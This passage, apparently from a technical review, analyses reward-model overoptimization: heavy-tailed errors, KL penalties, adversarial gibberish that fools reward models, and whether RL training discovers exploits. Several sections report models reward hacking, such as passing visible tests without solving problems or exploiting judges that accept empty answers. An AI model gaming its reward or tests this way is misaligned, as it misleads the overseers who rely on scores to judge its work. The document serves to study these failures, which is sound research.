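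Many texts may share the same defect, and then their probabilities add up. If the defect requires three unlikely tokens at 10 nats each and the rest of the answer can be ordinary prose, the surprisal of the whole group is about 30 nats, and a score excess of 30 would offset it at β = 1. The Starling search maximized the score without regard to probability, so it was not designed to find such cases. A text with a lower score but a far lower surprisal could have a much higher ratio of score to surprisal. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences and can't rule out a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart. Their result is good evidence that this text is harmless under a KL penalty, but much weaker evidence about Starling's tail.

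### Reward-model failures on unusual inputs

Researchers can check every possible answer when answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every one-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Each model scored about 128,000 to 256,000 answers. All ten score distributions skewed to the right, with a few answers far above the rest.

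In the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the top answer was "LOVE", about 7 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 256,000 normally distributed scores would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 256,000 exponentially distributed scores would be about 11.5. So the tail is heavier than a normal one but could still be light. Much of the tail probably also reflects true value, since few words answer the question well and "love" is one of them.

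A directed search over three-token answers raised this model's best score from 4.6 to 9.4. With longer answers to a slightly different question, the search reached only 9.7, and many of the highest-scoring texts were ungrammatical. Each unlikely token adds surprisal, so if the score hardly rises with length, the score per unit of surprisal falls. However, the search may have missed better texts.

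In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for bad answers that three leading reward models preferred to ordinary ones. They trained a language model to produce answers that the target model scored above average but another reward model scored very low. Human judges rated these answers as worse in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B.

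The defects differed between models. Skywork's overrated answers repeated the prompt, Nemotron 70B's had gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B's lacked punctuation. Answers found for one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. Such texts may be far more probable than the Starling one, because most of their words can be ordinary and language models predict repetition well. But a success required only an above-average score, so these results show that the models misranked answers, but don't establish that any scores were enormous.

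Bukharin and colleagues also found that little can be learned about these failures from ordinary answers. In an experiment with a gold reward model, the disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among answers from the search (−0.70). After they added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data in each of two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded on the retrained reward models. This repair covers only failures that the search can find, and a search based on disagreement misses answers that both reward models overrate.

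*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. The target was an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork-Reward-V2, the series whose scores on partial mathematics answers had closely followed a normal curve. The table shows the average scores.

| Text scored | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
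| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Gibberish, first search | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second search | 43.8 | 100% |

Random tokens are as strange as the gibberish, but they score badly. The enormous scores belong to particular rare texts, so one can learn little about the highest scores by sampling random strings. The scores also depended on length. In the first search, texts cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. A search restricted to short texts, like the one on Starling, would have missed these high scores.

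Zhang and colleagues applied no KL penalty, so the high scores don't show whether these texts would matter under one. At 10 nats per token, 2,048 tokens have a surprisal of about 20,000 nats. Scoring 26 units above GPT-5's answers would then gain only 0.0013 units per nat, even less than the Starling text. The true surprisal may be much lower because the gibberish repeats itself. A KL penalty also might not suppress this kind of search. In a related experiment, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* reports a heavier upper tail under KL regularization than under a stricter penalty.

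### Whether training finds the exploit

The criterion describes the optimal policy, but a training algorithm can reinforce only answers that it samples. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with rewards from a language-model judge and no KL penalty. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers as correct, and the paper considered 14 kinds. Only 19 of the model's 174,760 initial answers were of these kinds, and three runs from an ordinary starting policy showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

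Lyu and colleagues then made the empty answers more common by adding them to the fine-tuning data, and the model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 33 runs. They had multiplied the initial frequency of each kind of empty answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 runs, the kind with the highest product was the first to take over. The kind with the highest acceptance rate was first in 6 of those runs, and the kind with the highest initial frequency was first in 2.

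Here the probability itself matters, whereas the KL criterion uses its logarithm. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step samples 76,800 answers, so a pattern with a surprisal well above 11 nats will probably never appear unless training first makes it more common. By this standard, the run would probably never sample the Starling text, whatever its score, even without a penalty.

However, training can make rare patterns common in stages. In the second gibberish search, only 1.1% of texts beat GPT-5's answers at the start, but all did by the end. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a kind of answer with a low initial product later replaced the kind that had won first, because the judge accepted it more often.

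*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives a further reason not to rely on initial frequency alone. In 325 training runs on programming tasks with loopholes, a policy that exploited them more often at the start sometimes took longer before half of its answers were exploits. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of answers per task all changed the timing. This is compatible with the result of Lyu and colleagues because they predicted which of several patterns would win within a run, while Deng and colleagues compared different starting policies and training set-ups.

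### Capability and the probability of exploits

If more capable models gave high-scoring bad outputs a higher probability, those outputs would have lower surprisal and a fixed penalty would protect less against them. Evidence on whether this happens is mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited a flawed reward in 8% of cases after training, while three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so in 45 to 50%. In contrast, *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden test results on long programming tasks, although even the strongest had some gap.

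Greater capability can plausibly either raise or lower the rate of exploitation. A weak model may be unable to find an exploit, but it may also be unable to do the task properly, which leaves shortcuts as its best way to pass the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that exploitation declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 exploited ambiguous problems at a higher rate. It could not rule out that exploitation had merely moved to harder tasks.

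Models of different sizes also differ in training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) therefore includes a comparison of sibling models, one of them DeepSeek-V3. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites results from a benchmark of this type, where the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a sibling trained further with reinforcement learning. This suggests that training against a reward can change the exploit rate a great deal at a given size, but it is only one pair of models, and the survey draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale.

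All these rates concern coherent exploits, such as passing visible tests without solving the problem. A better language model should give such exploits more probability if they require skill. It should give gibberish less probability, because it predicts ordinary text more accurately. Testing the conjecture about gibberish would require the log-probabilities that models of different sizes assign to the same high-scoring gibberish, which exploit rates don't provide.

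## Overoptimization curves in experiments

Researchers run tail measurements and searches on a reward model before optimizing against it. In optimization experiments, they raise the proxy score in steps and track a stand-in for the true value, which often rises and then falls. Heavy-tailed errors can cause this fall even if they are independent of the true value, and so can light-tailed errors that depend on it. The expected curves differ somewhat between the two cases.

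### The 2022 gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. This "gold" reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Since the labels contained no random noise, the proxies' errors came from their small size and limited data.

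They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and followed the gold score. They shifted the scores so that the unoptimized model averaged zero. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the penalty strength. A larger α makes the initial rise steeper, and a larger β makes the decline earlier and stronger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The fitted β fell smoothly as the proxy models got larger. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

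With reinforcement learning, the gold score took far more KL divergence to rise and then to fall than it did with best-of-n. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Most of the runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the additional proxy score was error. The penalty worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

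### Beyond the measured range

Both formulas eventually fall below zero, where optimization has left the model worse than it was at the start. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and crosses zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. A weak proxy that peaked at n = 6 would return to the baseline near n = 125, and one that peaked at n = 1,000 would return to it near n = 50 billion. For the reinforcement learning formula, the KL divergence at the zero crossing is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

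Gui and colleagues showed that if the true value is bounded and the error is independent of it with a power-law tail 1/x^ν, the remaining gain eventually shrinks like n^(−1/ν). Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, the gain shrinks exponentially in KL, and the curve flattens as it nears the baseline. The fitted formula, α√KL − β·KL, instead declines more and more steeply. With ν = 3, an independent error would leave only about a quarter of the gain when n goes from 1,000 to 60,000, if this rate already held at n = 1,000, but it would never take the gold score below zero.

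The successful prediction out to 10 nats is therefore evidence against independent heavy-tailed errors, but only weak evidence, because a curve that is about to flatten can look like a parabola for a while. A good fit is also weak evidence for a particular formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did.

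### The result for normal errors

Gao and colleagues also worked out what independent noise would do. If the true value V and the error X are independent and both normal, then

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Each additional unit of proxy score then adds a fixed amount of true value, equal to V's share of the total variance. The same formula holds approximately if V is normal and the error never exceeds a small bound. In both cases, a plot of gold score against proxy score would be a rising straight line. The measured plots rose and then fell, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something besides independent noise was involved.

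The first possibility includes heavy tails, but they expected the second, extremal Goodhart, to cause most of the decline, because optimization pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, and the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping. On this reading, α measures how much of the early gain is lost to noise, and β measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers.

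### What each explanation predicts

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true value decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true value. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the answers perfectly. Whether the true value declines depends on how the errors are distributed and which answers they favor.

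| Error | True value under strong selection | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of V, light-tailed | Normally rises or levels off | Grows slowly if V is light-tailed too |
| Independent of V, heavy-tailed | Can peak and fall back towards the baseline, never below it | Grows faster, and can jump at a small KL divergence |
| Dependent on V | Can peak and fall, even below the baseline | Can grow slowly or fast |

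The first row includes the word "normally" because with some errors, like the earlier exp(−x − √x) example, V can fall somewhat before it levels off above the baseline.

The true-value column describes thresholds and best-of-n. Under an exactly tilted policy, an independent error cancels out, as shown earlier, so true value never falls as the penalty weakens. If true value falls during reinforcement learning, then either the error depends on true value or the policy differs from the tilted one. The second is quite possible, since training reinforces only the answers it samples.

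A fall below the baseline under best-of-n would show that the errors aren't independent. The code-generation results described earlier include such falls. A decline that stays above the baseline is ambiguous, and it can occur even without heavy tails among the right answers or the wrong ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* demonstrates this with normal scores that are more spread out for wrong answers than for right ones.

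### Proxy scores as a measurement of the tail

When the gold curve is ambiguous, the proxy curve can help. Under best-of-n, the average proxy score at each n is the average maximum of n scores, so its growth reflects the upper tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* limits this growth to order √(ln n), or roughly √KL, for a normal tail. The table shows by what factor the gain in proxy score would grow between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the range Gao and colleagues added for their test.

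| Tail of the proxy score | Growth factor |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3 |
| Student t, 30 degrees of freedom | 1.4 |
| Exponential | 1.6 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.7 |
| exp(−√x) | 2.4 |
| Power law, x⁻³ | 4.3 |

A score proportional to √KL would grow by a factor of 1.30. Gao and colleagues had trouble fitting the proxy scores exactly, but describe them as roughly linear in √KL and, for best-of-n, slightly concave. This is the pattern a normal tail would give, and it is far from what a strong power law would give.

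A light-tailed score rules out a heavy-tailed error if the error is independent of V. Independent errors in this experiment would therefore have been light-tailed as far out as the best answer in 60,000, and the gold score should hardly have declined. It did decline, which suggests that the errors depended on V. An extremely mild heavy tail, such as a Student t with 30 degrees of freedom, could be undetectable in the proxy curve. But it is unlikely to have caused the decline, because true value was still rising at n = 512 with such errors in the simulations by Gui and colleagues.

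The argument does not cover answers rarer than one in 60,000, which reinforcement learning may reach. The proxy scores in those runs also grew roughly like √KL, without a jump at small divergences, but a training algorithm may fail to find a jump that exists. The argument also depends on the scale on which the score is reported. Best-of-n uses only ranks, so a proxy could add a heavy-tailed independent error to V and then compress the result into a light-tailed score without changing any selection. Its error on the reported scale would then depend on V.

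Kwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. Their samples from open reward models looked light-tailed, so they think dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found. In a footnote, they leave two other explanations open. A better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors where the open ones do not, in which case their Theorem 1 would account for the decline. The proxy curves make the second explanation less likely, because they come from OpenAI's models. Theorem 1 would not be enough anyway, because it proves that policies with a high score and little KL divergence exist but doesn't predict a gold score that rises and then falls.

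### Peak gains and the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true value grows roughly like

√min(ln M, K).

Their model treats the answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they carry no information about any others. Even a perfect use of the data can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws limits the gain to

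σ · √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The KL budget limits the gain to σ · √(2K), as derived earlier for any policy and a normal V. The lower of the two limits applies. If p were 1%, 600 comparisons would support at most about 2.6 nats of useful optimization, and 300,000 comparisons about 8.7 nats. This closely resembles best-of-n, because more data amounts to more candidates to choose from, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

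To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its preference labels. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n. Across ten values of M, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. The fit was nearly the same when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting. When they trained on noisy preferences, where about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, the line explained about 95% or 96% of the variation.

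Those percentages do little to distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, because the two are almost linearly related over this range. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. The data do exclude much faster growth, since √M explained only 80% of the variation and M only 57%.

The rule also describes only the peaks. Aouad and colleagues plot complete best-of-n curves for four training set sizes, up to about 8 nats, but don't report how far, if at all, the gold score falls after its peak. Their theory doesn't predict a fall either. The proxy in their construction equals the expected true value given the data, so its average score is correct for every policy. A larger KL budget therefore can't reduce true value, which would rise and then level off. A decline requires a worse proxy, and the theorem doesn't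 describe how such a proxy fails.

The good fit is therefore weak evidence about proxy errors. It is better evidence that the gold score lacks a heavy upper tail, since its best values grow so slowly. The gold scores for four sample prompts were not exactly normal, but all four distributions had a longer lower tail than upper tail.

### Judges that give verdicts

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reported curves for generative reward models, which write a verdict as text instead of producing a score. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges learned from its verdicts, some answering immediately and others reasoning first. During training, a language model wrote two stories for each prompt,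 the small judge picked one, and an update made the chosen story more likely relative to the rejected one.

The gold judge's rating fell most clearly when the policy's own judge reasoned before giving its verdict and both that judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, with a separate scale for each judge. A drop of 302 points means the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time. The size of the drop depends on where one stops, because the ratings fluctuate a good deal. At step 450, ten steps before the end, the gold rating was still 577.

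Over eight matched pairs of runs, the gold rating ended an average of 130 points below its peak with reasoning judges and 60 points below with judges that answered immediately. Part of this drop comes from choosing the peak afterwards. If the ratings of a typical run's 47 snapshots had independent noise with a standard deviation of 30 points, a run with no real decline would still finish about 67 points below its highest rating. The average drop of 60 points with judges that answered immediately may therefore reflect little or no overoptimization.

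A verdict records only which story won, so an enormous error in favor of one story counts no more than a slight preference. This prevents a few gigantic scores from dominating training with a KL penalty. Heavy-tailed errors could still affect which stories win, as they do in best-of-n, but the decline shows that overoptimization doesn't require gigantic scores. The experiment can't test the formulas of Gao and colleagues, because the stored KL values had been smoothed and some were negative. Raychev and colleagues therefore don't offer their fits to these values as evidence.

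Experiments with a gold judge also can't detect errors that the proxy and the gold judge share, and here both came from the same family of models. A different judge compared the best policies from the two kinds of training in two of the settings. It preferred the policies trained with immediate answers in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the advantage that the gold judge had found. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the policy with the highest gold rating began with the same line.

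## Policies produced by actual training runs

The formula for the tilted policy covers every possible output, including those the reference policy produces once in a trillion attempts. A training run uses only the outputs the model samples and changes the model in small steps. It may therefore never reach the tilted policy, or the policies that Kwa and colleagues proved exist, which have enormous scores and almost no KL divergence.

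### How a policy-gradient update works

The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, repeats four steps:

1. Sample an answer y from the current policy π.
2. Score it with the reward model.
3. Subtract a baseline, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt. The difference is the answer's advantage, A.
4. Change the model's parameters by η · A · ∇ ln π(y), where η is the learning rate and the gradient points in the direction that raises the probability of y fastest.

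Training makes sampled answers more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It changes the probabilities of unsampled answers only as a side effect.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out the average effect of such updates. In their simplest setting, each output has its own logit, the number that the model converts into a probability, and this logit grows at the rate

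π(y) · A(y).

As with the empty answers that Lyu and colleagues studied, the probability itself matters here, not its logarithm. In the earlier score distribution with the tail x⁻³, all answers scoring above 10,000 can be treated as one output with a probability of 10⁻¹² and an average score of 15,000. The product of the two is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. A habit that appears in a tenth of all answers and has an advantage of 1 gives a product of 0.1, which is about seven million times as large. Whenever the average score is finite, the product goes to zero far out in the tail, however heavy the tail is.

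Shang and colleagues prove a related result for a proxy that is wrong only on outputs with a very low initial probability. For a limited time, training on this proxy produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, even if each update uses the exact gradient over all outputs. But the larger the error, the lower that initial probability must be, and the proof assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover enormous errors.

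### Outputs too rare to sample

If a class of outputs has a probability of 10⁻¹², a run that samples 10 million answers has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to prove that training on a model's own samples can require exponentially many attempts. *MInTRL* (2026) describes a run with a limited number of samples as behaving as though rewards above those it sampled did not exist. Under the x⁻³ tail, the highest of 10 million scores is usually near 215, so answers that score 10,000 have no influence on training.

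A single success during training may not be enough for a model to learn a behavior. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. They then applied GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses the group's average as the baseline. Across 400 runs, the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn to switch. Runs with about 10 such groups expected had a one in ten chance of learning to switch, those with 35 had an even chance, and those with 80 had a nine in ten chance.

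When switching was too rare, training made it rarer because it kept rewarding the familiar tool. But with four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. If an output with a probability of 10⁻¹² also had to appear about 35 times to have an even chance of being learned, training would need 35 trillion samples. However, the puzzles gave a reward of at most 1 for a success, and an output with an enormous score might be learned after appearing fewer times.

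Some developers also deliberately exclude rare outputs. During training, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) samples only from the more probable tokens at each position, partly to avoid reinforcing extremely improbable ones.

### Reaching rare outputs in stages

The 1 in 100,000 figure depends on the output's probability staying at 10⁻¹² throughout the run. Suppose an exploit combines three independent features, each present in one answer in 10,000. In 10 million answers, each feature appears about 1,000 times. If each one raises the score by itself, training can make them common one after another until the full combination appears. Training can't build up the exploit this way if only the full combination scores well.

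*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a formal version of this contrast for a simplified language model. If only the finished answer earns a reward, the number of scored samples needed grows like 1 divided by the answer's initial probability, so it can be exponential in the answer's length. With a reward after each token, the number can grow only linearly with length. Reward models usually score complete answers, but a half-finished exploit may already score above average, as in the gibberish search that began with a success rate of 1.1%.

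Training can also spread a behaviour to cases where the model never tried it, because raising one output's probability raises that of similar outputs. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules, yet its tendency to switch to that tool for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Training on the other rules had given it a general habit of switching.

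Greater capability could also improve exploration. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. This is weak evidence about current models, since it covers only two sizes of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues also warned that their trends might not hold once models can manipulate a proxy deliberately. A model that can work out how its scorer behaves may give an exploit a substantial probability from the start, in which case calculations that treat exploits as rare samples no longer apply.

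### When one score dominates an update

If a run samples an extreme answer, its effect depends on how the algorithm calculates the advantage. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers in a group score 0 and one scores 10,000. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts only the group's mean, which gives the extreme answer an advantage of 9,375. The original GRPO, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, also divides by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is then only 3.9, and it would be the same if the top score were 10. In a group of G answers, a single outlier's advantage cannot exceed √(G − 1).

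Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits how much one score can dominate, but it also shrinks the differences between ordinary answers. The standard deviation in the example is about 2,400, so a one-point difference becomes 0.0004, and the model learns almost nothing about ordinary quality from that group. GRPO doesn't divide the KL term, so for this prompt the normalization has the same effect as multiplying β by about 2,400. This factor differs between prompts, so training doesn't optimize for the tilted policy of any single β.

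PPO and GRPO also stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, since the answers were sampled. This limits the probability of a whole answer only loosely. If each token in a 100-token answer became 20% more likely, the answer would become about 80 million times as likely.

### Estimated KL penalties

The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible texts, so training software estimates it from sampled answers. Let r be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the current policy's. Two common estimates are K1 = −ln r and K3 = r − 1 − ln r. Both are correct on average, but their gradients may not be. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of estimate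 and placement by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics.

| Estimate | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average, whatever β is. GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that nearly every implementation makes this mistake. Shah and colleagues got better results with the correct gradient, on mathematics and other subjects. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a corrected version of K3.

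For rare outputs, the wrong gradient matters a great deal. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that K3 in the loss penalizes KL(π₀‖π) instead of KL(π‖π₀), which leads to the policy

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (λ − U(y)),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Under this reversed penalty, giving a very improbable output a share α costs only −ln(1 − α) nats, however improbable it was. Consider again the text that Kwa and colleagues found by searching Starling, which scored 2.57 above average. Producing it 1% of the time costs 13.35 nats under the intended penalty but 0.01 nats under the reversed one. At β = 0.1, its best share is practically zero under the intended penalty and about 96% under the reversed one.

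This calculation treats the text as a single choice. Tang and Munos point out that for sequences of tokens, the usual loss doesn't match the gradient of any divergence between whole texts. Still, a run with this loss may be protected against rare exploits mostly because it never samples them. Even with correct gradients, training in Tang and Munos's experiments settled some distance from the tilted policy, though the distance shrank with more samples.

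### Adjusting or dropping the penalty

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes training models to write positive film reviews while adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at several different targets. With no limit on the divergence, the model produced phrases such as "worth watching" regardless of context. This exploit used common phrases, which a training run can easily sample.

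*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent version of the policy being trained, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and progress slows. If each stage reached its optimum, k stages with the same β would multiply the original probabilities by exp(kU/β). Ten stages at β = 1 would therefore match one stage at β = 0.1.

Other recent methods drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that models trained to reason at length move far from the initial model anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left it out because the reference model didn't fit in memory. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

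Other papers report problems without a KL penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily, and a penalty coefficient β of only 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025) found that removing the penalty improved results on a reasoning test but worsened them on general benchmarks. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), errors increased during training without the penalty when rewards were sparse, but the penalty in that paper keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself instead of the original model.

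The case for dropping the penalty comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers, where the reward has a fixed maximum and no error can be enormous. *DAPO* distinguishes these tasks from RLHF. With an unbounded reward model and no penalty, the optimal policy produces the highest-scoring text, and only limited sampling and the decision to stop keep training from reaching that policy. Stopping early may have much of the effect of a penalty, as it did in the runs by Gao and colleagues.

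### How far trained policies move

Measured KL divergences vary widely. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the divergence rose from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on grade-school mathematics but reached only 0.003 in an unsuccessful run on harder problems. With a lower learning rate, it stayed near 0.0002. Training logs often show per-token averages, so these numbers may correspond to much larger divergences over whole answers.

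Trained models mostly choose tokens that were already plausible under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where the base and trained models' predictions differed strongly. The trained model's first choice had a base probability below 1% at only about 5% of these positions after training with DAPO, and at almost none after training with SimpleRL. But many plausible choices can add up to a very improbable text. If a trained model always picked tokens with a base probability of 10% at 100 positions, its answers would be 230 nats away from the base model.

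*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) checked which questions models could solve at least once in up to thousands of attempts. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models still solved 93% to 99% of the questions that their base models could solve. At most 2% of the questions the trained models solved were new. One trained model gained the ability to solve 48 questions and lost it for 175. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. These results concern correct answers, but the same sampling limits apply to errors that a proxy scores highly.

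### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n

A policy's KL divergence has two parts: how far the distribution of scores has moved, and how far the choice among answers with equal scores has moved. If no answers tie, best-of-n changes only the first part, so none of its divergence comes from changes that don't affect the score. This helps explain why it comes so close to the best policy with the same KL divergence, a result that *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves in a limiting case.

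Reinforcement learning also changes wording, length and style. If a trained model opens every answer with a phrase that the reference policy used in one answer in 20, this adds 3 nats of KL divergence even if the phrase has no effect on the score. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could pick the best of about 54 answers and raise a normally distributed score by 2.3 standard deviations. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) describes a similar waste, in which training concentrates on a few of many equally good answers. The tilted policy would keep the relative odds of those answers.

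Each training step also builds on the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it would if small changes accumulated in the same direction. For best-of-n, KL divergence is only about ln n. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize, since a small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour greatly while a large one may not affect the score at all.

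### Reward errors that help or stall learning

Besides rare errors, Shang and colleagues studied errors on outputs that a policy produces often, and found that some of these speed up learning. In one experiment, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. When the mediocre output was more likely at the start, training on the true reward first moved almost all probability to it and then stalled, because updates become tiny once a policy nearly always gives the same answer. When a proxy wrongly gave the mediocre output −1, training moved directly to the best output.

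The delay can provably be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If p is the best output's initial probability, escaping takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) units of time, compared with at most p^(−1) on the direct route. The proven ratio between these times grows slowly as p shrinks.

The same mechanism makes it harmful to give a bad output a mediocre score. The policy can get stuck on that output even if the best output scores highest and perfect optimization would find it. An error that is harmless in theories of the optimal policy can therefore ruin an actual training run, even if the errors aren't heavy-tailed.

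In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, each answer had to satisfy two formatting constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In other cases, half credit worked and rewarding only complete success failed.

Shang and colleagues also used the theory to evaluate reward models. Ordinary rank accuracy counts every misranked pair, but their version ignores a misranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average, since training will rarely reinforce it. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured the gain with a separate gold reward model. The new measure usually predicted the gain better than rank accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers didn't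 consistently help.

### Prediction without independence

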